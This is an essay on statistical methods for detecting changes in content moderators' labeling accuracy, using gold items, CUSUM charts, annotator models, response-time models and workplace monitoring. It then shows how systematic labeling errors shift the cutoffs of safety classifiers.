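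Detecting a change in a labeler's threshold directly takes fewer gold items than detecting it through her accuracy. In the first section's example, the labeler's hit rate fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and her false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.02. If half the gold items are harmful, her accuracy drops from 92.5% to 89%, and detecting that drop takes about 1,070 items per window. Detecting the rise in her threshold, c, from 0.18 to 0.61 takes about 390.

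Ranking labelers against each other is a separate problem from detecting a change in one of them. Buser and colleagues' reliability study used 1.2 million planted images that 728 airport screeners had seen over four years. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The numbers agree with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

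r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If moderators differ from each other as much as screeners do, a moderator who sees 37 harmful gold items a shift would need about six shifts to reach 0.8, and nearly 30 if only a tenth of her gold items were harmful. An employer who dismisses someone over one bad week may therefore be acting on a score that is low mostly by chance.

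Crowd workers' accuracy seemed to be predictable much sooner. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their later accuracy with an error of 3.4 percentage points, and using 200 tasks only reduced the error to 3.0 points. Guessing that every worker was average gave an error of 6.9 points. But this method works only when workers' accuracy is stable, as it was in that study, so it can't be used to find out whether accuracy changes.

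### The CUSUM chart

Comparing two windows also means deciding in advance when the second one begins. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by updating a running score after every gold item and signaling a change when the score reaches a limit. Page published the method in 1954, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) explains its use for hospitals. Statisticians have also used it to monitor individual surgeons. *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* (Omar) reports that educational researchers had explored it by 1999.

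The score S starts at zero and changes with each item:

S = max(0, previous S + W)

W = ln(e₁ / e₀) after an error

W = ln[(1 − e₁) / (1 − e₀)] after a correct answer

Here e₀ is the normal error rate and e₁ is the error rate the company wants to catch. For a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, e₀ is 0.05 and e₁ is 0.10, so each error adds 0.693 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.054. While the labeler is at 95%, the score falls by 0.017 per item on average and keeps returning to zero. At 90% it rises by 0.0207 per item on average, so reaching a limit of 3 would take roughly 145 gold items, or about two shifts. The true average is nearer 110 because the score can't fall below zero during a run of correct answers.

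The floor matters even more before accuracy declines. Without it, a labeler who answered 1,000 gold items at 95% accuracy would have a score of about −17. If her accuracy then dropped to 90%, she would need another 800 gold items, or almost 11 shifts, to get back to zero. *Debate*, a discussion of methods for monitoring surgeons, gives this delay as the reason for never letting the score go negative.

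Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM updated after each item detects changes substantially faster than a chart that groups items into samples. However, the CUSUM also raises false alarms. Their approximation for these charts gives the following averages for a labeler whose accuracy never changes.

| Limit | Gold items to signal a fall to 90% (limit ÷ 0.0207) | Shifts to signal | Shifts between false alarms | False alarms a day among 1,000 labelers |
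|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1.9 | 17 | 59 |
| 4 | 194 | 2.6 | 51 | 20 |
| 5 | 242 | 3.2 | 144 | 7 |

With a limit of 3, a company of 1,000 labelers would question about 59 people a day whose accuracy had not declined. A limit of 5 delays detection by a little over one more shift and seems a better choice for a large team. Hubig and colleagues suggest choosing the limit by simulating many sequences with the normal error rate, recording the highest score in each, and picking a limit that only, for example, 1% of those scores exceed. In their simulations, most charts still had little chance of catching a real decline, because a large hospital treated only about 105 patients a year for a given indicator. A labeler answers that many gold items in a day and a half.

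The method assumes that the company knows the normal error rate. If a labeler's usual rate is 7% instead of 5%, her score hardly drifts down and would reach 3 about every four shifts. Each labeler therefore needs her own baseline, which takes several weeks of gold items to measure. The method also assumes that errors are independent, but lapses probably aren't, since someone who stops paying attention may miss three items in a row.

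Difficulty can be built into the weights. Following the version for patients at different risk, let q be an item's normal error rate among all labelers and let R be the factor by which the odds of an error would increase:

W = ln[R / (1 − q + Rq)] after an error

W = −ln(1 − q + Rq) after a correct answer

The fall from 95% to 90% corresponds to an R of 2.11. An error adds 0.74 on an item that people get wrong 1% of the time and 0.46 on one that they get wrong 30% of the time. A correct answer subtracts 0.01 on the easy item and 0.29 on the hard one. This makes a labeler who happens to get a hard batch less likely to set off the alarm.

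The same chart can track misses if it uses only harmful gold items. If the hit rate falls from 90% to 80%, each item adds 0.044 to the chart's total on average, so reaching a limit of 3 takes about 68 harmful gold items. That takes two shifts if half the gold items are harmful, but nine if only a tenth are.

### Estimating accuracy without gold

Gold items are expensive, and companies often have several people label the same item anyway. The overlaps contain information about who is accurate. Suppose that Anna and Ben agree with each other on 90.5% of items, and that Carla agrees with each of them on 81.5%. If errors are independent and equally common on harmful and acceptable items, the accuracy of each person follows from these three numbers. With e = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair, Carla's accuracy is

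½ × [1 + √(e_AC × e_BC / e_AB)] = ½ × [1 + √(0.63 × 0.63 / 0.81)] = 85%

The others come out at 95%, although nobody ever looked up a correct answer.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, extends this to any number of labelers and gives each one a confusion matrix, with separate error rates for harmful and acceptable items. It first estimates these matrices from the majority vote, then recomputes the probable true labels with more weight on reliable labelers, and repeats with the new labels until the estimates stop changing.

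Facebook has used a Bayesian relative of this model, called CLARA, which estimates a confusion matrix for every reviewer and requests another review only when it isn't confident enough in the label. In production, it saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting, according to *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020). The team says that simple mistakes commonly result from fatigue or pressure, but gives no data on this. It also says that reviewers' mistakes are often correlated with the item's difficulty, which breaks the assumption of independent errors. *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes* presents a later system at Meta that monitors labelers through functions for their hit rates and correct approvals.

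The basic models assign each labeler a single, constant accuracy. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that its estimate of a worker's quality stabilizes as labels accumulate, which is desirable only if the worker's accuracy doesn't change. In a running average of this kind, a labeler who has done 10,000 items at 95% accuracy and then a full shift at 85% still has an average of 93.7%.

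Real workers' accuracy seems to vary. In the platform records behind *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), a worker's accuracy on a single set of tasks sometimes differed from her overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Some of the difference must be chance if some sets were small, and some sets were probably harder than others.

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter to track each annotator's accuracy over time without gold labels. The filter keeps many weighted guesses about the annotator's current accuracy. When an annotator contradicts what is almost certainly the right answer, a guess of 95% keeps only 0.05 of its weight and a guess of 80% keeps 0.20, so the estimated accuracy falls. The guesses also move slightly at each step, so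 old evidence gradually loses its influence. The method beat majority voting and tracked annotators' true accuracy quite well. Jung and Lease later treated a crowd worker's right and wrong answers as a time series and used it to predict the quality of the worker's next label.

The analyst has to choose how far the model's estimate of accuracy can move at each step. If the steps are large, the model reacts to every unlucky hour, and if they are small, it reacts too late. A CUSUM with a badly chosen limit has the same problem. Hourly estimates for one labeler are still poor because these models can't make up for too little data. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) assumes that label quality changes with a worker's attention. A good fit would show that quality changed, but not that attention caused the change, since a harder batch could produce the same pattern.

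Another option is to relabel old items, as school testing companies do to check whether raters' standards have drifted. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that the usual analysis of such data fails and that only one that accounts for how the items were chosen for rescoring works. For example, the hypothetical labeler flagged 135 of 1,000 items, and 90 of those 135 were harmful. If a manager sends her the 135 again and her errors are random, she will flag only about 83 of them, or 62%. Her threshold will seem to have risen sharply even though it hasn't changed. In practice some errors would repeat, so the drop would be smaller.

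### Recognized, easy and outdated gold

All the calculations above assume that people treat gold items like any other item, but labelers may notice gold items that don't look right. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta and colleagues, reports visible artifacts or implausible scenes in 34% of the planted airport images they had rated for realism. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, warns of a similar problem in moderation, for example when reviewers normally look at a user's history or when an old post describes a danger that has passed.

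If a labeler spots 30% of the gold items and takes care to get all of them right, a fall in her accuracy on everything else from 95% to 90% lowers her gold score only from 96.5% to 93%. This hides almost a third of the decline and raises the number of gold items needed to detect it from about 430 to about 630 in each window. Labelers are more likely to recognize gold items they have seen before. The airport libraries held about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them a year. At 75 gold items a shift, a moderator would get through 1,000 in less than three weeks. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises allowing plenty of time to prepare a large and varied enough set of gold tasks, and moderation teams have to keep preparing new ones.

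Changes in judgment are hard to detect with easy gold items, even when nobody recognizes the items. If a labeler's threshold rises by 0.43, her misses on the obvious killing from the earlier example go from about 0.1% to 0.5%, while her misses on the veiled insult go from 31% to 47%. At the airport, the average hit rate on planted images rose above 90% over the four years, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 because nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

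They also compared the planted images with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to pass these tests, but they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted ones. A gold score is therefore more useful for tracking changes in a person's accuracy than for estimating how many violations she catches.

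A policy change causes the opposite error, in which careful labelers fail gold items. If a new rule reverses the right answer for 4% of the gold items and nobody updates them, a labeler who applies the new rule with her usual 95% accuracy will score about 91%. CUSUM charts would signal a drop in accuracy across the company within days. An analyst can recognize the outdated items by checking whether the extra errors are all on the same items, which fatigue wouldn't explain.

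Shared drift is harder to detect. Experts who write the gold labels may drift along with the labelers, just as auditors may, and the gold scores will then stay at 95%. Overlapping labels don't help either, because if Anna, Ben and Carla all start approving a kind of insult that makes up 5% of the queue, they still agree with each other as often as before and the model's estimate of their accuracy hardly moves. The Light-weight model, for example, assumes that most workers don't mislabel on purpose, but workers can drift together without meaning to.

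The best protection is a small set of items that experts from outside the queue relabel every few months without seeing the old answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at Pinterest for an AI labeler. Pinterest repeatedly tests the labeler on refreshed gold sets made by policy experts and sends a random sample of its daily items to people. This catches changes in the policy, the content or the model, but it too would miss drift among the policy experts themselves.

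### The cost of showing disturbing items again

Every harmful gold item exposes a moderator to disturbing content that the platform has already labeled. With 75 gold items a shift, half of them harmful, a moderator whose queue is 10% harmful sees 180 harmful items a day instead of 150, an increase of 20%. If 2% of the queue is harmful, the number more than doubles, from 30 to 66. Gold items added to find out whether distress causes errors could therefore cause some of that distress. Nobody seems to have measured how the extra exposure affects moderators.

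Some of this exposure is avoidable. If the aim is to detect fatigue, the gold items can be spam, counterfeit goods and harmless pictures, because a tired person should make more mistakes on those too. These items would miss errors caused by looking away from violence, so a few graphic ones would still be necessary, preferably ones the labeler has never seen. Overlapping labels also add exposure, since three people watch a beating that one could have judged. A system such as CLARA reduces the number of viewers by collecting additional labels only when they are needed, and text items can be used for much of the remaining measurement of thresholds.

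## Finding changes in attention with timing data

If 5% of the queue has reference labels, the other 95% of a moderator's decisions go unchecked. The software can time every decision without needing more labels or exposing anyone to more violent content. Timing is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because it measures how long a decision took, not whether it was right.

### What the software can record

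For *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) wrote a script that logged clicks, keypresses, scrolling, mouse movements and window changes while Mechanical Turk workers did small tasks. Moderation software could also log how many seconds of video a labeler plays, her use of blur or skip controls, and runs of identical labels.

The time an item stays open can differ from the time spent working on it. Mechanical Turk's recorded times were off by an average of 21 seconds for a task that took 73 seconds, because workers often accept several tasks and leave them open. A moderator may leave an item open while she recovers from the previous one, and the delay would look like close study in the log.

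Video playback records are the most direct sign of avoidance, but how to interpret them depends on the label. A moderator who sees a beating in the tenth second can remove a three-minute video at once, so stopping early is normal before a removal. If she stops early and approves the video, she has approved footage she hasn't seen. Even full playback doesn't prove that she was looking at the screen.

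### Why average speed is a poor signal

A labeler who speeds up may have learned the policy, stopped reading, or begun closing violent videos early. The image workers in Hata's study got 25% faster without losing accuracy, and speed did not predict agreement among the Setswana students. Fatigue can also slow people down. In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, sensitivity (d′) fell and correct responses slowed from the first half of a session to the second.

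Judgment can change without any change in speed. Annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) often adopted a language model's suggested labels but didn't finish sooner.

Some projects set a minimum time. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), for example, requires crowd workers to spend at least five seconds on a task. This catches people who click through without reading, but not a tired moderator who gives eight seconds to a post that needs 30.

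A labeler's average time per item can hide lapses in attention. Suppose she normally takes 18 seconds per item. If she starts clicking through 5% of items in 3 seconds each and staring blankly at another 5% for 33 seconds each, her average is still 18 seconds.

The fastest and slowest responses are more informative than typical ones. In *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024), people responded faster on average when they had lapsed than when they were engaged in the task. In mice, however, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* found that the slowest responses were a sign of disengagement. A useful monitor therefore has to check for both unusually fast and unusually slow responses.

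The variability of response times can also indicate a change in attention. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, the response times of 18 people became more variable over a ten-minute task as their sensitivity (d′) fell. Neither change appeared when the same people then did the task with a large loss at stake.

### The slowdown on hard items

Ten seconds is fast for a long post and slow for a two-word insult, so the software should compare each time with the time that labeler would normally need for that item:

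ln(time) = usual speed + b₁ × ln(length) + b₂ × difficulty + b₃ × category switch + b₄ × (difficulty × hours worked) + random error

The category term accounts for any slowdown when the labeler moves from, say, spam to hate speech. *Training object class detectors with click supervision* (2017) describes task switching as well known to raise response times and lower accuracy. The coefficient b₂ measures how much she slows down on hard items, and a negative b₄ means this slowdown shrinks during the shift. That might happen if she stopped weighing the evidence and gave every item the same quick look.

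*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports how long 1,854 American adults took to choose which of two invented posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs. People took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, which meant they had to weigh the topic, the author and the replies. They were fastest when only one post contained a severe slur.

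Response times for single decisions were very noisy. The features that Davidson varied explained only about 6.6% of the variation in log response times, after adjusting for each person's usual speed and for practice. One quick answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that a labeler's attention has changed, but the software can compare the labeler's times on many hard and easy items.

Suppose 150 of the 1,500 items in a labeler's shift are hard, and the logarithm of her adjusted times has a standard deviation of 0.6, so a typical time is off by a factor of about 1.8. If she slowed down by 31% on hard items in the first half of the shift and not at all in the second, comparing the two halves would detect the change about three times in four. If the slowdown only halved, the comparison would detect the change about one time in four. The gold items from a single shift can reveal only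 a very large drop in accuracy.

The software also needs an estimate of how hard each item is. It could use disagreement among earlier labelers, but not for items that nobody has labeled yet. Davidson tested another possibility by giving the same pairs to six reasoning models, AI systems that write out intermediate steps before they answer. People took 26–39% longer on the fifth of pairs where a model wrote the most than on the fifth where it wrote the least. A company could use the length of a model's reasoning as a rough difficulty score.

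Davidson's participants were not moderators, compared posts instead of judging them one at a time, and made too few decisions to get tired. No study has yet tested whether the slowdown shrinks with fatigue, or whether labels get worse when it does.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model uses answers and times together to separate several causes of error. It treats a decision as noisy evidence that moves up and down between two boundaries, here "harmful" at the top and "acceptable" at the bottom. The labeler answers when the evidence reaches one of them. Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, describe its parameters:

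- The drift rate v is how quickly the evidence moves toward a boundary. It is near zero for ambiguous items.
- The boundary separation a is the labeler's caution. Wider boundaries make decisions slower and more accurate.
- The starting point b is her bias before she sees any evidence, where 0.5 is halfway between the boundaries.
- The non-decision time t₀ covers taking in the item and pressing the button.

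For a labeler who starts halfway, with v measured toward the correct answer:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean time = t₀ + (a / 2v) × (e^(av) − 1) / (e^(av) + 1)

A hypothetical labeler with v = 0.5, a = 6 and t₀ = 12 seconds labels 95% of items correctly and takes 17.4 seconds per item on average. The table shows what happens if one thing about her work changes.

| Change | Parameter | Misses | False alarms | Seconds per harmful item | Seconds per acceptable item |
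|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 4.7% | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Fatigue: she takes in evidence less well | v falls to 0.3 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Fatigue or hurry: she settles for less evidence | a falls to 3.6 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Avoidance: she looks away from graphic items (figures for those items only) | t₀ falls to 5, v to 0.3 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Threshold shift: she expects acceptable items | b falls to 0.35 | 12.0% | 1.8% | 18.4 | 16.0 |
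| Threshold shift: everything seems milder | v falls to 0.35 for harmful items and rises to 0.65 for acceptable ones | 10.9% | 2.0% | 18.7 | 16.4 |

Weaker evidence and lower caution lead a labeler to make the same errors, but she slows down when the evidence is weaker and speeds up when she is less cautious. A rest might help if she has slowed down, while a lower quota might be enough if she has sped up.

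The two threshold shifts look almost the same in the table, but the model predicts a difference in the time she spends on harmful items she wrongly approves. If she expects acceptable items, as she might in a mostly benign queue, she spends about 3.9 seconds deciding on the harmful items she misses and 6.7 on those she catches. If everything seems milder to her, as desensitization might cause, she spends equally long on both. Timing could therefore help distinguish an effect of the queue from an effect of exposure, but the comparison would take weeks because she would miss only four or five harmful gold items a shift.

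Bian and colleagues cite a 2010 study by White and colleagues, in which people with different anxiety levels had to tell words from non-words. The model revealed differences that an ordinary analysis of response times missed.

Moderation doesn't fully meet the model's assumptions. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists these as continuous accumulation of evidence, a single stage of processing, constant parameters, and fast responses. A moderator who reads a comment, checks the author's history and opens the policy goes through several stages. The model is more likely to work on short comments than on videos, where t₀ depends mostly on the length of the clip.

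It could also go wrong in preference judgments, which developers use to train language models. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the model to estimate a group's average preference between two AI answers, treating a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. With the caution value in the table, their formula would count a choice made after one second about 12 times as heavily as one made after the average decision time of 5.4 seconds. A labeler who clicked without reading would have far more influence than a careful one. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so developers could deal with lapses before adopting the method.

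### Switching between attention and lapses

The table assumes that a labeler works the same way all day. A hidden Markov model instead assumes that she switches between states that nobody can observe directly, such as attentive and lapsed. Each state has its own typical response times and answers, and on every item she either stays in her current state or moves to the other.

Bian and colleagues combined the two models for a task in which people distinguished a cartoon face with a short mouth from one with a slightly longer mouth. In the lapsed state, people were guessing, so drift was zero and the starting point was halfway between the two choices. Patients with major depression were engaged less of the time than healthy people and took longer to decide when they were engaged. The 2024 study used a similar task, and healthy people were right 84.3% of the time when engaged and 55.3% when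 lapsed.

Many of the moderators surveyed for *I've Seen Enough* had symptoms of depression. If they resembled these patients, quick lapses would lower their average decision time and slower attentive decisions would raise it, so the average might not change.

Suppose a labeler has a 1% chance of lapsing on each item and, once lapsed, a 90% chance of still being lapsed on the next. She answers unusually fast on 5% of items when attentive and 40% when lapsed. After a long run of answers at ordinary speed, the model's estimate of the chance that she has lapsed is about 1.5%. One fast answer raises it to 16%, a second in a row to 59% and a third to 90%.

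*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) explains that researchers have to interpret each of the model's states from the behavior in it, because swapping the state labels leaves the fit unchanged. A slow state might reflect daydreaming or careful reading, and only gold items could show which.

Runs of identical labels can also be evidence of a labeler's state. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, a two-state model reproduced the long runs in monkeys' decisions, but a one-state model did not. But similar posts arriving together in a moderation queue would also cause runs.

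Timing may not add much. In *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, modeling rats' choices and response times together gave similar states to modeling their choices alone. But the researchers knew what evidence the rats had seen on every trial, whereas a platform lacks a reference label for about 95% of a labeler's items, so timing should be more useful to a platform.

### Predicting label quality from behavior

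Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested whether activity logs could predict the quality of crowd work. In one task, 21 people ticked the nouns in lists of 40 words and handed in 185 usable lists. A model using clicks, checkboxes and the gap between reported and actual working time correctly predicted whether a list would reach 80% accuracy in 83.2% of cases, compared with 62.7% for always guessing that it would. The logs also predicted scores on a reading test, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.26.

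For the noun task, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33 when the model used only behavior and 0.89 when it also used the worker's identity. Workers apparently kept to their own level of quality from one list to the next. That makes bad workers easy to identify, but it is little help in detecting when a good worker is temporarily doing worse.

Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) got a more modest result in a follow-up, *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*. They recorded 106 workers judging whether web pages were relevant to a search, and the workers were right 65.8% of the time. For workers who were not in its training data, the model correctly predicted whether a label was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for always making the same guess. A decision tree similar to the one from 2011 did worse than the constant guess.

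Behavior was more useful for combining labels. When Goyal and colleagues weighted each vote by the predicted chance that it was right, the combined labels were 72.0% accurate, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority and 66.7% for the Dawid–Skene method. The 72.0% came from the best of several cutoffs, so accuracy in a new project would probably be somewhat lower. In a separate test, using behavior to decide when an item needed another label reduced the number of labels needed by 9% without lowering accuracy.

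*MmmTurkey* (2016), which describes the logging tool that Goyal and colleagues used, summarizes work by Kazai and Zitouni that compared crowd workers with trained judges on 160 behavioral features. A similar comparison might suit moderation, with experienced moderators as the standard. But their habits may include shortcuts, and a new moderator who reads more slowly isn't necessarily careless.

None of these tasks involved harmful content. Tasks such as tagging or outlining objects also involve many actions that can be recorded. *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (2016) cites work in which annotation time and the number of points in an outline predicted the outline's quality. A moderator may read a comment without moving the mouse and then press one key, so there is little to measure except the time.

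### A rule for breaks and relabeling

Timing and gold items can make up for each other's weaknesses. Timing covers every item but can't show that a label is wrong, while gold can show this for only about five items each half hour. A company could combine them as follows:

1. The software counts an answer as fast if it falls within the fastest 5% of the labeler's normal times for items of that length and difficulty.
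2. If she gives 11 or more fast answers among the roughly 95 items in a half hour, the software offers her a paid break and sends the fast items to a second labeler.
3. If she also got at least two of that half hour's gold items wrong, the second labeler redoes the whole half hour.

Suppose the labeler lapses on 18% of items, as in the first section, and half of those lapses are fast. If the gold set is half harmful, she gets about 85% of it right. The probabilities below assume that timing and gold-set results are independent.

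| Trigger | False alarms a day among 1,000 attentive labelers | Chance of an alarm in a half hour with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 11 fast answers | 128 | 72% |
| 2 gold errors | 361 | 16% |
| Both | 3 | 12% |

For a single half hour, timing is much the better alarm. Its 128 false alarms would add seven or eight hours of relabeling a day, about one person's shift, plus the breaks. Requiring both signals to raise an alarm would nearly eliminate false alarms and the extra work they cause. The combined alarm would still fire at least once in 87% of shifts if the lapses continued all day.

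The rule depends heavily on the guess that half of all lapses are fast. If the labeler stared at the screen during lapses, she would give fewer fast answers than usual and the alarm would almost never sound, so the company needs a similar count for very slow answers. A batch of nearly identical spam would set off the alarm for people who were working well, so the software should check whether many labelers sped up on the same items. It also needs a baseline from periods when gold scores were normal, or a labeler who was exhausted from the start would look typical.

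The second labeler should get a mix of the fast items and some from the same half hour that were labeled at normal speed, so that the company can tell whether the quick labels were worse than the rest. Relabeling graphic videos exposes another person to them, so the company could relabel only those that were approved without being played to the end.

### Privacy and the strain of monitoring

Rzeszotarski and Kittur warned that a logging script can send sensitive data without the user noticing, and they let workers choose whether to upload their logs. A moderator can't refuse as easily when her employer asks for them. Logs of when she blurs or skips content are especially revealing. If she starts blurring every video of one kind of abuse, her manager may learn something about her health or her past that she never chose to tell anyone.

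The rule above needs only a time, an item and a label, so a company could apply it without recording keystrokes or mouse movements. The company could also delete individual times after a few weeks and keep them out of performance reviews.

Monitoring may itself cause distress. It can also distort the log, as when the TikTok moderator kept refreshing an empty queue. Labelers who know that fast answers count against them could wait before clicking, which would hide their lapses and lengthen their shifts. Those who fear losing their jobs may avoid blur controls or breaks that would help them.

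The possibility of a large loss stopped d′ from falling in the ten-minute laboratory experiment. The experiment didn't test how that pressure affects people who watch violent videos for months, so an employer can't conclude from it that penalties would keep them attentive. Neither Rzeszotarski and Kittur nor Goyal and colleagues tested whether the logging distressed workers.

Before using the rule on everyone, a company could randomly assign half of its teams to timing alarms that only the labeler sees and the other half to alarms that also go to her manager. Comparing distress questionnaires and gold scores after three months would show whether the manager's involvement improved accuracy, increased distress, or both.

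## What systematic labeling errors do to safety classifiers

A labeler who wrongly approves an insult leaves that one insult online. If a developer trains a safety classifier on her labels, the classifier may approve similar insults on every account, long after she has rested or left the job. Scattered errors mostly cancel out in training, but the classifier learns errors that many labelers make on the same kind of item.

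### How labels become decisions

Developers usually divide labeled items into training, validation and test sets. They adjust the classifier on the training set until its score for each item, a number between 0 and 1, predicts the labels as well as possible. They then use the validation set to choose the cutoff, the score above which the platform removes an item or blocks a request. Finally, they count misses and false alarms on the test set, which they did not use in training. If one team labeled everything, its errors are in all three sets.

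Some developers leave the cutoff at 0.5, while others choose it to meet a target. Suppose a platform sets the cutoff to catch 95% of the items labeled harmful in its validation set, but the labelers approved the subtlest fifth of the harmful items. If the classifier has learned to approve those too, it will catch only 76% of all harmful items. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a stricter rule that sets the cutoff at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier misses none of them. Under this rule, one harmless item labeled harmful can determine the cutoff. If a tired labeler flagged a cooking video and the classifier scores it at 0.02, the platform will treat nearly everything as harmful.

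Errors also spread when developers build new labels on old ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains a classifier on the public dataset WildGuardTrain and keeps its safe and unsafe labels unchanged. GPT-4.1 then adds a harm category and a jailbreak strategy (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), but only to items labeled unsafe. Items labeled safe are automatically marked benign on both. A harmful prompt mislabeled as safe can therefore enter training with three wrong labels, without GPT-4.1 ever checking it. *GLiGuard* describes the original labels as human, but *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes the wider WildGuardMix collection as a mixture of human and model labels, so a model may have made some of these errors.

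*Safety Through Reasoning* gave a language model each item with its label and asked it to explain why the item was or wasn't harmful. A wrong label would then come with an explanation defending it. The paper filtered and regenerated poor explanations, which may have removed some of these defenses of wrong labels.

### Random, class-dependent and item-dependent noise

Label noise is random if every label has the same chance of being wrong. It is class-dependent if labelers miss harmful items at one rate and flag acceptable ones at another. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) compares class-dependent noise to a medical test whose false positive and false negative rates differ but don't vary with the patient's age. Noise is item-dependent if some harmful items are easier to miss than others.

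Random noise does the least damage. If labelers flip a share τ of all labels at random, a classifier whose true error rate is e will disagree with the labels at an expected rate of

τ + (1 − 2τ) × e

With τ at 10%, classifiers with true error rates of 2% and 5% appear to have error rates of 11.6% and 14%. The better one still looks better, so developers can still choose the classifier that fits the labels best, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. But the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, so they need more labels to detect it. The number required grows roughly with 1 / (1 − 2τ)², which means about 1.6 times as many labels when τ = 10%.

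A labeler's lapses produce random noise only if she is as likely to approve harmful content as to remove harmless content. If she always clicks "approve" during a lapse, she adds only misses, which *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats as a special case of class-dependent noise. If her threshold for what counts as harmful rises, the noise is item-dependent, because she still removes depictions of killings but lets more veiled insults through.

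### How class-dependent noise moves the cutoff

Let η be the true probability that an item is harmful, given everything the classifier can see about it. Let ρ₁ be the labelers' miss rate and ρ₀ their false-alarm rate. An item can end up with a harmful label because it is harmful and the labeler caught it, or because it is acceptable and she flagged it by mistake. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) adds the two:

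learned probability = (1 − ρ₁)η + ρ₀(1 − η) = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)η + ρ₀

A classifier that predicts the labels perfectly learns this probability instead of η. If it flags items above 0.5, the true probability at which it starts flagging is

η = (0.5 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

The table applies this to the hypothetical labeler from the first section. The last two rows assume that the classifier separates harmful from acceptable items as well as she does when rested (d′ = 2.93) and that 10% of items are harmful.

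| | Start | Threshold shift | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate ρ₁ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate ρ₀ | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| True probability at which the classifier flags | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Harmful items the classifier misses | 25% | 29% | 27% |
| Acceptable items the classifier flags | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Even with perfect labels, this classifier would miss 24% of harmful items. The labeler would miss the same share if she aimed only to agree with her auditor. Class-dependent noise does modest damage by comparison. After the threshold shift, the labeler's misses double, but the classifier's rise only from 25% to 29%.

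The cutoff rises when ρ₁ is larger than ρ₀ and stays at 0.5 when they are equal. If the labeler clicks "approve" on one item in nine without looking, the cutoff is 0.60, nearly as high as after the threshold shift. If she clicks "remove" on those items instead, it falls to 0.46 and the classifier removes too much. If labelers missed half of all harmful items, a classifier trained on their labels would flag nothing at a cutoff of 0.5.

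As long as the labeling error rates ρ₁ and ρ₀ add up to less than 1, the learned probability rises with η, so the classifier still ranks more harmful items above less harmful ones.

### When labelers miss particular items

The formula assumes that labelers miss killings and veiled insults equally often, which isn't true of a labeler whose threshold has risen. Suppose a typical insult of a certain kind seems 0.4 standard deviations more harmful than her cutoff. She misses 34% of these insults at first, and 51% after her threshold rises by 0.43 standard deviations. She now labels just over half of them "acceptable," so the classifier learns a probability of 0.49 that they are harmful and approves them all.

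When her miss rate rises by 17 percentage points, the classifier's can therefore rise from zero to 100%. Her labels for killings hardly change, and the classifier still flags every killing, so it would look fine on a test set with plenty of obvious violations.

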